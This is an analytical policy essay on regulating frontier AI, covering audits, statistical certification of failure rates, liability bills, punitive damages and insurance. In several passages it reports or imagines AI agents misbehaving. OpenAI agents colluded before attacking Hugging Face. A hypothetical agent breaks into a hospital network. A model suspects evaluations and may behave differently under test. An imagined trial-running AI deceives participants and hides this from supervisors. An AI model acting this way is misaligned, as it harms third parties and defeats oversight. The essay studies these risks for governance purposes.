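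None of the three would override stronger state laws. A bipartisan draft in June, by contrast, included a three-year restriction on state rules, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. One of the SAFE AI Act's sponsors calls the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). California may use that freedom. On 18 November it published recommendations for safety standards set by the state, according to the Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*.

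The bills do not clearly define when officials may use emergency powers. The July version of the FRONTIER Act allows emergency orders when there is an "imminent catastrophic risk", which it defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). An official would have to judge how likely a disaster must be and what evidence is enough. Even then, an order works only on copies that the developer controls. After announcing its part in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI took more than a week to find the last active copy of its research model, and nobody can recall a model that the public has already downloaded.

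Under the same version, verification organisations are to check that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This resembles the economists' test for reasonable care, but it does not quantify the benefits or the risk. A model could also pass because it benefited its developer and customers, even if third parties bore most of the risk.

### What an auditor would examine

An audit can be anything from reading a company's documents to inspecting its models and questioning its staff. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe a serious audit, in which auditors would verify a company's claims about safety and security and compare its conduct with its own policies, the law and good practice elsewhere. The auditors would examine four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the model, theft of models or data, and social harms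 such as addiction.

Much of this auditing work concerns the company more than the model. Auditors would ask who can stop a test or delay a release, how the company protects its computers and what it does with models it has not released. A model can do well in every isolated test and still cause harm if the company runs it with the safeguards off.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves:

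| Level | What auditors can conclude | Practicality |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on what the company tells them | The best current practice, proposed as a minimum for frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more confidential information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
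| AAL-3 | Similar questions, taking still less on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived them about anything important | Not yet feasible |

METR's review of the Hugging Face incident would probably rank near the bottom of the AAL scale, because its researchers could not examine how OpenAI had handled the earlier warnings. An auditor working at AAL-2 would expect to see records of this. A company determined to hide something might still succeed at that level, because only AAL-4 rules that out.

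Auditors also need to be willing to deliver bad news. A company that pays its auditor can replace it, so the auditor has some of the divided loyalty that troubled Boeing's in-house certifiers. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties, make staff wait before moving between auditors and AI companies, and stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. They also want a body to supervise auditors, like the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States. The FRONTIER Act adopts part of this idea by having the government license verification organisations, under conflict-of-interest rules that PolicyRisk summarises.

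### Certifying a failure rate

An auditor can check whether a company follows its rules, but someone still has to decide how safe a model must be. Levy and Perl point out that no major AI law sets a numerical limit on the acceptable risk. They propose that a public authority first fix an acceptable probability of failure and the range of situations in which it applies. Testers would then calculate an upper limit on the model's real failure rate and compare it with the acceptable probability. This separates the political decision about acceptable risk from the technical work of measuring risk.

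The simplest calculation is the one that Kalra and Paddock applied to fatal crashes of driverless cars. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

A thousand trials without a failure therefore show only that the failure rate is probably below three in a thousand. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one of them fails. A sufficiently safe model can also fail this test. A model that fails once in two million trials, half the allowed rate, has only about a 22% chance of completing three million trials without a failure.

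Even a failure rate of one in a million requests may be too high. At that rate, a model that received a billion requests a day would fail 1,000 times a day. That might be tolerable if each failure were a bad recipe, but not if it were working instructions for a biological weapon. Proving by trials alone that an aircraft system meets the limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours would take three billion hours, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight. Engineers therefore also reason from the design and the failure rates of individual parts, but nobody understands the inside of a frontier model well enough to do the same.

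Levy and Perl's method reduces the number of trials needed by measuring how close a model comes to failing. It makes many small random changes to an input, such as a camera image, and records the model's confidence in the wrong answer it rates most likely. If those scores follow a bell curve, testers can estimate how often the model would choose a wrong answer, even if it never does so in the trials. On small neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance, where the exact answer can be calculated, the estimates were within 1% of it.

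The method is promising for systems with a narrow task, such as automatic braking, on which Levy and Perl demonstrate it. It is less suited to frontier models. It assumes that scores follow a bell curve, which is not always true, and the estimate is most sensitive to this assumption when failures are very rare. The method also covers only random errors, not deliberate attacks, which are among the main dangers of a model that can write malicious software.

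### Why trials of AI are not independent

The 3/n rule assumes that each trial provides new information and that the trials resemble real use. Suppose a tester writes 3,000 scenarios and runs 1,000 slight variations of each, making three million trials. If the model responds the same way to every variation of a scenario, the tester effectively has 3,000 trials, and the upper bound is one in a thousand. Real models fall between this case and full independence. Research cited by Levy and Perl found that small changes in wording or format made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5–20% of the time.

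Users do not choose their requests at random, either. Someone who finds a way past a model's safeguards can publish it, and a prompt that random testing would almost never produce may then reach the model thousands of times a day. Every copy of the model has the same weakness. Copies can also influence one another, as OpenAI's agents did before they attacked Hugging Face, and millions of trials with agents working alone might not have predicted that.

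### Other obstacles to certification

Aviation's software standard requires engineers to trace every requirement to a test and every piece of code back to a requirement. Code without a requirement counts as a fault even if it works. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) explains why this method does not work for AI. A model's behaviour comes from training, so there are no lines of code to match with requirements, and the same input can produce different outputs. Even in aviation, tracing shows only that software does what its designers specified. The specification can still be dangerous, as it was for MCAS on the 737 MAX, which largely worked as specified.

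Without such a standard, developers and buyers rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. Scores become misleading once developers train their models to raise them. In a computer simulation in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026), keeping the questions secret narrowed the gap between scores and users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. An official safety test would give developers an even stronger reason to train for the score, since failing would keep a product off the market.

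A model may also recognise that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This does not prove that it behaved better as a result. But if a model is more careful when it suspects a test, three million perfect trials are weak evidence of how it behaves otherwise. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic or study records of actual use, although they can do the latter only after release.

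Developers change their models, the surrounding software and the safeguards throughout the year, so Brundage and colleagues warn that parts of an audit can become misleading within days or weeks. An annual audit like the one Illinois will require can cover slow-moving matters such as management and security. For the models themselves, Brundage and colleagues recommend automated monitoring and a new review after any major change or serious incident.

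Other regulators also have to deal with products that change after approval. When a company changes a software tool that helps certify aircraft, aviation rules require it to work out which earlier findings no longer hold. The FDA lets makers of medical AI submit a plan of future changes, with performance limits, and requires a new review only if a change goes beyond the plan. Zietsman considers this the closest any regulator has come to giving an AI approval an expiry date. The FDA's approach would be harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because a small update can affect thousands of uses that nobody listed.

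A company may never sell its most capable model. Kierans and colleagues warn that developers may use their best systems internally for long periods to speed up research, out of regulators' sight. The summaries that California requires give the state some information about this use, but no power to intervene. A rule on internal use also needs a clear starting point, because developers test and use a model in stages during training. The amount of computing power could set that point because it is easy to measure and known in advance, though it is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

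### Objections to licensing

Critics argue that licensing protects established companies. If getting a licence cost $20 million, it would take 0.1% of annual revenue from a company that earns $20 billion, but 40% from one that earns $50 million. Large developers can also afford lobbyists to shape the standard around their own methods.

Most proposals address this objection by exempting smaller firms. According to PolicyRisk, the July FRONTIER Act applies to developers with revenue from $50 million and reserves its strictest duties for those above $5 billion. Revenue is a poor measure of danger, however. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* mentions SSI, a start-up worth about $32 billion. A company like that could build a very dangerous model before it had any sales. A threshold based on computing power or research spending would cover such a company and still exempt ordinary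 start-ups, few of which train frontier models. The government could also pay for the tests, as it partly would if its own evaluators ran them, but this would shift some of the cost from developers to taxpayers.

The other main objection is that reviews delay releases. If a model stays competitive for a year, a six-month review takes up half of its commercial life. People also go without the model's benefits during the review, such as finding flaws in software before criminals do. Foreign developers might also catch up, since an American licence would not bind a Chinese company that releases its model elsewhere.

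Customers can keep using the previous model during a review, so they lose only the improvement. Regulators can also shorten the delay by testing during development, or by letting a developer give the model to security teams before the general public. Foreign competition is a stronger objection to reviews than delay, particularly if other countries' models are only a few months behind. But it does not apply equally to every danger. If an American model attacks other companies' computers during a test, the victims are harmed just as much even if a Chinese model might have done the same later.

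An administration could also abuse a power to block releases by punishing a company it dislikes or suppressing a chatbot that criticises the government. A vague standard would make that easier. Court review, as in the Senate draft, would help, but judges would need a standard to check the decision against. Officials could also approve a favoured company's model despite bad test results. Publishing the results, with dangerous technical details removed, would make both kinds of abuse harder to hide.

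## Liability and insurance rules for frontier AI

The Trump administration prefers to rely on the courts for AI safety. A court can wait until someone is hurt before deciding how safe a model had to be, whereas a licensing authority has to decide in advance. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). But the existing rules rest on the assumption that a person did the harm, and American courts have barely begun to decide who pays when an AI agent does it.

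### Where negligence falls short

Suppose a freight company tells an AI agent to reschedule its deliveries after a storm. The agent breaks into a hospital's network to find a free loading bay and crashes the emergency department's computers. A patient suffers brain damage because her treatment comes too late, and she sues both the freight company and the agent's developer.

To win a negligence claim against an AI agent's developer, an injured person must show that the developer owed her a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused her injury. She generally has to identify a specific precaution the developer should have taken, and not releasing the agent does not normally count. Courts treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care, so she has a good case if the developer left out a monitoring tool that its competitors use, but a weaker one if it did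 everything they do.

A company can be negligent even when it follows common practice. In 1932 Learned Hand, the judge in the barge case, held a tug company liable for not carrying working radios, although few in the trade did. Working radios were already on sale, but Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI reliable. Negligence law would therefore require developers to take only well-established precautions, and victims would bear the remaining risk.

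Causation is also hard to prove, because an agent may act differently each time it gets the same task. Experts might have to rerun the scenario many times to estimate whether the missing precaution would have prevented the injury. Courts usually ask whether it more likely than not would have. If a monitoring tool would stop 40% of break-ins by agents, a developer that omits it may escape liability for every break-in, even if the tool is cheap.

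The two defendants can also blame each other. The developer trained the agent, but the freight company chose its task and what it could access. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, considers it "unsettled" whether developers must secure their models against contributing to harm or whether users share the responsibility (quoted in Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

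### The Senate hearing on rogue agents

On 30 September 2026, Senator Josh Hawley held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. He considers an agent a product and wants its maker to pay if reckless design lets it crash a hospital's emergency room or shut down a bank. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes his position as unusual in his party, since several other Republicans on the subcommittee stressed competition with China instead.

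Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, was more optimistic about civil law than about criminal law. He told the senators that judges could adapt old principles of liability to new technology, and that the Federal Trade Commission could already act against unfair practices. Criminal hacking laws, however, often require proof of intent, a test that lawmakers wrote for human offenders. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reports that Ohm recommended strict liability for developers and deployers when a cyber incident involving AI causes serious injury or death. Someone injured this way would then not have to identify the missing precaution.

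The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal hacking law, includes an offence that requires only recklessness about the damage. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) think a prosecutor could plausibly use this offence against a company that switches off a powerful model's safeguards while leaving the model some connection to the outside world. But the offender must still have intended the unauthorised access, and no court has decided how to apply that requirement to an AI agent.

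The lawyers cite two precedents. An appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program had spread through university, government and military computers without further instructions from him. Another court allowed a suit against Porsche over a remote software update that had damaged a customer's car. In both cases, someone deliberately sent the software to other people's machines. The precedents therefore help mainly against a company that knew its agents were getting out, and less against one that believed it had sealed off a test.

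Victims can already sue under the hacking law, but only if someone has violated it, so they face the same problem of intent. Ohm suggested that Congress amend the law to let people sue developers and deployers for losses from an agent's cyberattack. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

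### Liability bills in Congress

Three bills would fill different parts of this gap:

| Bill | Sponsors | What it would change |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley | Treats AI systems as products and creates a federal product liability claim |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy | Extends the hacking law to operators and developers of AI agents |
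| CLAIM Act (draft) | Representative Lori Trahan | Makes developers liable for harm even if they took reasonable care |

The bill introduced by Senators Hawley and Durbin would settle nationally whether a chatbot or agent is a product (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). A plaintiff would still have to address whether the product was defective.

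Hawley and Murphy announced the second bill the day after the hearing. The Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026) describes its main provisions in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. Operators would face civil and criminal liability if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. Developers would face the same liability if they knew or should have known that their agent could hack, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Murphy said executives might go to prison. Both the federal government and state attorneys general could bring cases.

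For developers, "should have known" and "reasonable steps" amount to a negligence test. Negligence is easier to prove than the reckless design Hawley described at the hearing, and it is an unusually low bar for a crime. As a basis for compensation, the test removes the need to prove intent but keeps the other weaknesses of negligence, because a developer that followed the industry's best practice would still owe nothing.

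Trahan released her draft on 7 October. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. It comes closest to what Ohm recommended. By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the three proposals.

The administration's position remains vague. Its AI task force warned companies on 9 October to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, but Eastland notes that it did not say what would happen to companies that disobeyed. The threat of liability works best when a company can estimate what it would have to pay.

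### The European directives

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive written with physical goods in mind. Injured people must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

The new rules make defects and causation easier to prove. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions. It remains responsible for defects caused by its own updates, and it cannot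 use its terms of service to exclude liability.

The directive has gaps that matter for frontier AI. Only individuals can claim, so a company in Hugging Face's position would get nothing. Individuals can claim only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, or loss of data they did not use professionally. Software that a developer never puts on the market, such as OpenAI's research model, is not covered. A manufacturer can also usually escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. AI developers will probably rely on this defence often, since even they cannot fully predict what their models will do.

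In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, which would have covered some of the missing claims, those based on fault, including claims by companies. If a claimant showed that a developer or user of AI had broken a relevant duty of care, the court could have presumed that the breach led to the system's harmful output. Claimants could also have demanded evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Fault-based claims therefore depend on the law of each member state.

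### Weil's proposal

Weil wants liability to be the main instrument for governing frontier AI. He starts from the risk that a more capable model imposes on people who get little of the benefit. A tax could correct this externality if anyone could measure the risk of each release, as scientists can roughly measure the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide. Nobody can do that for AI, but a court can often trace an accident to a particular system and the companies behind it.

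Strict liability gives developers a reason to invent new precautions, whereas negligence requires only established ones. It also spares courts from deciding what reasonable care means for a technology that few people understand. American judges could impose strict liability without new legislation by treating the development of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting. However, that doctrine generally excludes activities in common use, so it fits the training of a dangerous new model better than the everyday use of a chatbot.

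Second, the law would require developers to carry liability insurance in amounts that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that is too optimistic about its own model would then have to persuade a more cautious insurer to cover it. If no insurer offered an affordable policy and investors would not put up enough capital instead, the developer could not release the model. This resembles a licence that insurers grant or refuse, and Weil admits that it is partly a form of advance regulation.

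The third part deals with catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. If an accident kills millions of people, the developer will be bankrupt and the courts may not be functioning. Weil would therefore make developers pay for that risk earlier, through punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse.

In "Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence", Gabriel Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial. It cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. A jury finds that using the system also carried a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Punitive damages equal to that loss would be split among the participants, so each would receive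 $20 million on top of the $100,000 for their own harm.

Weil's calculation charges the whole risk to one accident, which is right only if every release leads to an accident of that kind. If only some do, the award has to be larger, because the developers that are lucky pay nothing. Let p be the chance of the catastrophe, L its cost, and q the chance of a related accident small enough to compensate. The punitive award in each accident should be

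D = p × L / q

If a flaw in a release has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, the expected loss is $1 billion. If the same flaw has a 1-in-10 chance of causing a smaller accident, each such accident must carry $10 billion in punitive damages for the developer to bear that expected loss.

Suppose the developer has $50 billion in assets and could halve both risks for $200 million. Without punitive damages, the most it could lose in the catastrophe is those assets, so its expected loss is $5 million. The precaution would save it only $2.5 million, so it wouldn't take it. With punitive damages, the precaution cuts its expected payment from $1 billion to $500 million, so it takes the precaution. It would then go ahead with the release only if it expected a profit of more than $700 million before paying for the precaution and damages.

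### Limits on punitive damages

American law would not currently allow such an award. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, which Weil thinks plaintiffs could rarely prove in AI cases. He argues that state courts or legislatures could drop that requirement. The federal constitution would still limit the size of awards, though. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional.

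If the smaller accident did $10 million of harm, a $10 billion award would be a thousand times the compensation. An award of nine times the compensation would be $90 million, and the developer's expected payment would be $9 million, less than 1% of the risk it created.

Some precedents are more favourable to large punitive awards. In 1993 the Supreme Court upheld one more than 500 times the compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions if it had worked. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) the Court limited this reasoning to potential harm to the plaintiff, and most victims of an AI catastrophe would not be parties to the lawsuit. A legislature could try to avoid the problem by turning the award into a civil penalty owed to the state, but the Constitution also forbids excessive fines.

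Insurance law is another obstacle, because California and New York generally forbid insurers to pay punitive damages, on the ground that wrongdoers should bear their own punishment. Under Weil's scheme, these damages are closer to a price for risk than a punishment, and insurers' caution helps only if they include the damages in the premium. A statute adopting his proposal would need to let insurers cover them.

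### Disputed probabilities and missing warnings

Even a court that was free to make such awards would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. Small differences of opinion change the result enormously:

| Chance of the $10 trillion catastrophe | Expected loss | Award, if smaller accidents have a 1-in-10 chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | $100 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | $10 billion |
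| 1 in 1,000,000 | $10 million | $100 million |

Weil replies that every policy for reducing the risk depends on some estimate of it, including a regulator's decision about how strict to be, and that a jury would know more than the regulator because it would have seen how a particular system failed. This is a fair reply, but a regulator can require a cheap precaution without knowing whether the risk is one in a thousand or one in a million, while a jury has to name a sum. The developer has to predict that sum years in advance if the threat of paying it is to influence what the developer does.

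The proposal also works only if small accidents happen. If a model behaved well until it could do overwhelming damage, q would be close to zero and there would be no near miss to punish. Weil accepts in *The limits of liability* (2024) that developers would then have too little reason to be careful, but he sees no strong reason to expect this pattern. In the summer of 2026, agents from several companies did limited damage in ways that suggested larger dangers, which gives his view some support. However, models that can recognise a test might also learn when misbehaviour is likely to be caught.

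A developer might also prevent small accidents without reducing the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose a filter cuts the chance of a compensable accident from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 but leaves the chance of catastrophe unchanged. If courts still award $10 billion, the developer's expected payment falls from $1 billion to $100 million, although the public is hardly any safer. A court that recognized this could raise the award to $100 billion, but few companies could pay that much, so the developer would again be judgment-proof.

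The opposite mistake is also possible. A developer might halve the chance of catastrophe with a precaution that does nothing about ordinary accidents. Unless the court noticed and reduced the award to $5 billion, the developer would have paid for the precaution and saved nothing on punitive damages. Courts would have to adjust awards for how closely the accident was related to the catastrophe, which makes an already difficult calculation harder.

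Foreign competitors might avoid the awards entirely. Weil concedes that strict rules could push developers abroad, and that an American court may be unable to collect from a company with few American assets. 葉 reports that the British security firm Mindgard got Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot lets anyone download, to produce information on making biological weapons. If someone used such information in the United States, the victims would have trouble making Moonshot pay. A treaty requiring each country to enforce the other's judgments would solve this, but Weil doubts it is practical.

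### Liability or regulation first

Weil wrote his article in reply to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see liability as useful but secondary, mostly filling gaps until a regulator has proper powers over frontier AI. They doubt that lawsuits can deal with very large harms, worry that strict liability would discourage innovation, and point out that courts develop new rules slowly. They also worry that some developers will ignore the threat of liability because they underestimate the danger.

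Weil answers the concern about innovation by separating AI's benefits from its risks. If a model benefits people who do not pay for it, the government can subsidise that kind of development with grants or prizes. Letting all developers leave their accident costs to others is a poorly aimed subsidy, because the most dangerous developers gain most. He also thinks regulation would hold back innovation at least as much as liability would for the same reduction in risk, since regulators know less about the models than developers do and would make some rules too strict and others too lax.

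The two sides disagree less about speed and overconfidence than they appear to. Weil agrees that legislatures should act early, because developers respond to the liability they expect. His insurance requirement is meant for companies that misjudge their own risk. Boeing's managers, who did not believe that MCAS was dangerous, would have needed a similar requirement. But once the law decides which capabilities are dangerous and how much insurance each requires, a public body has to measure those capabilities, and it would do much of what a regulator does.

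Weil's critics also suggested the Price-Anderson Act, which combines insurance with a cap on nuclear operators' liability, as a possible model, but he rejects it. Engineers know how to make a reactor safe, so a regulator can order the necessary precautions and the cap does limited harm. Nobody has comparable rules for very capable AI, so he wants developers to bear full liability for the worst outcomes. In his view, the cap makes sense only to people who value liability mainly as a way to compensate victims.

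This argument is strong for accidents costing, say, $20 billion, which a large technology company could pay in full if its liability were not capped. It is weaker for a $10 trillion catastrophe, because the company's assets would limit what it could pay even without a cap. For that risk, Weil's proposal depends on the near-miss awards, which are the part current law is least likely to allow. Liability alone therefore probably cannot control the largest risks, as van der Merwe and his colleagues argue, but Weil is right that regulation without liability would leave developers little reason to look for dangers the rules do not cover.

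Some harms fall outside both versions of liability. Weil mentions election interference, and a developer whose published model helps rivals catch up, which pushes another company to release something unsafe. No court would hold the first developer liable for that. Governments are often immune from lawsuits, and officials care more about political consequences than financial ones, so liability would do little to restrain governments if they took over the leading AI companies.

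### What insurers cover

Weil's plan depends on insurers, which have been cautious. Most business policies did not mention AI, so insurers might have had to pay for losses they had never priced. Many American insurers use standard wording from Verisk, which from January 2026 offered them an optional clause that excludes generative AI from general liability cover. W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, drafted a much broader exclusion for policies covering directors and professional mistakes.

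Other insurers sell cover for AI. Since 2018 the German company Munich Re has insured businesses against AI tools that perform worse than promised, and in 2025 underwriters at Lloyd's of London began covering claims over chatbot errors through a start-up called Armilla. These policies deal mainly with ordinary commercial losses. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. The full $300 million would pay 3% of the $10 billion award in the example.

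Insurers are reluctant to cover AI partly because thousands of customers may use the same model. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss. It expects to pay $100 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will almost never pay more than $130 million. If every customer uses the same model and a single flaw affects them all, it will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average payout is the same, but the insurer now has to keep $10 billion available, and it will charge higher premiums to do so.

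Compulsory insurance could stop releases because insurers lack the capital to cover them, even when a model's expected benefits exceed its risks. If the law set the required coverage low enough for insurers to provide, it would leave the largest risks uncovered.

### Proposals modelled on nuclear power

Some researchers would have the government insure risks that the private market cannot. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Cristian Trout proposes that frontier developers bear strict but limited liability for the most serious accidents and carry compulsory insurance. In a companion paper, he suggests that the state insure the risks above that limit and charge developers a price set using surveys of experts. A price based on the danger would make developers pay for the extreme risk before anything went wrong, whereas nuclear operators paid only a nominal fee for the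 guarantee that Congress gave them in 1957.

Developers could also copy the nuclear industry's shared fund, to which every operator contributes after an accident at any plant. If the six companies that signed the White House accord each promised $5 billion, $30 billion would be available to victims, and each company would have a direct interest in the others' safety. A similar interest led nuclear operators to inspect one another's plants.

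AI developers would find this harder because they are rivals. Most American utilities did not compete for the same customers, so they could share what they knew. An inspector from one AI company could learn another's secrets, and these could be worth more than the inspector's company contributed to the fund. Close cooperation might also break antitrust law. Hawley said at the September hearing that AI companies wanted an exemption, which LaCasse reports he opposed. An independent insurer could inspect all the companies without the same conflict of interest.

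### The boiler insurers

In the nineteenth century, insurers inspected the steam boilers they covered. Boilers exploded often, usually because of corrosion, poor construction or careless operation. In 1854 engineers and mill owners in Manchester founded an association to inspect members' boilers, and British companies soon combined inspection with insurance. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company brought the idea to the United States in 1866, a year after an explosion on the steamboat *Sultana* killed more than 1,000 people.

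Boiler insurers inspected each boiler before insuring it and regularly afterward, and they could cancel the policy if the owner refused to make repairs. They typically spent more on inspections than on claims, so customers were buying inspections as much as financial coverage. This partly answers the common worry that insurance makes people careless, because the insurer could check what mattered most.

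The inspecting companies reported far fewer explosions among the boilers they covered than among others. This suggests that inspection helped but doesn't prove it, because the companies turned away dangerous boilers and careful owners were more likely to want inspections. The covered boilers would therefore have exploded less often even without inspection. Owners could also decline inspection, including those who most needed it.

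Voluntary insurance seems not to have been enough. By about 1910, more than forty years after the Hartford company began, North America had some 1,300 to 1,400 boiler explosions a year, partly because the number of boilers had grown. Massachusetts adopted a compulsory boiler code in 1907, after an explosion at a shoe factory killed 58 people. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a national code in 1915, other states adopted it, and explosions declined. Better materials also helped, so the code was not the only cause. Insurers contributed too, because their engineers helped write the standards after decades of learning why boilers failed.

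Boilers suited this system unusually well because they exploded often enough for insurers to calculate the risk, one explosion did not cause others, and an inspector could see a corroded plate. Everyday accidents with AI agents, such as deleted files and minor security breaches, have some of these features. Insurers could learn from thousands of claims and require customers to limit what an agent may do. A catastrophe from a frontier model has none of these features. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in 2022 that insurers generally reduce risk less than proponents claim, often because they can make more money by excluding a danger or raising the premium than by studying it.

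### Whether passing an audit should limit liability

Developers have more reason to accept an audit if passing it protects them in court. An early version of SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have given them a defence against claims for injury or property damage if an approved private body had certified their model. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, also from 2025, would have shielded developers from some lawsuits over mistakes when professionals such as doctors used their products. To qualify, developers would have had to publish technical information about their models.

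Such protection helps careful developers, because a jury that sees a terrible injury may conclude in hindsight that a reasonable precaution was inadequate, and developers cannot easily insure against that. A clear standard also helps small companies, which cannot afford years of litigation.

The main drawback of making audited developers immune from suits is that they lose their reason to deal with dangers the auditor missed. Suppose a model passes its audit but still has a 1% chance of doing $1 billion of harm. A $1 million repair that halved the risk would prevent $5 million of expected harm, but an immune developer would save nothing by making it. The developer would also have a reason to look for the least thorough auditor, and the victims, who had no say in the choice, would bear the harm. The Supreme Court gave a similar reason in *Wyeth v. Levine* for letting patients sue over FDA-approved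 drugs.

Legislators can give a passed audit some legal effect short of immunity. It could count as evidence of reasonable care, or protect the developer only from punitive damages, and the protection could end as soon as the developer learned of a danger the auditor had not considered. Under the new EU product liability directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the injury in question, but following those rules does not automatically protect the manufacturer from a claim.

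Protecting audited developers from punitive damages would fit ordinary negligence law reasonably well, because a developer that commissioned a serious audit and acted on it was probably not reckless. But it would undermine Weil's scheme, which uses punitive damages to charge developers for the risks that remain after they have taken every known precaution. Good records can provide some protection without any new rule. Cohen and colleagues advise companies that loosen safeguards for a test to write down the risks, the containment measures and who approved the decision, since this can help rebut a charge of recklessness. But the record would help a victim if it showed that the company recognised the danger and went ahead without dealing with it.
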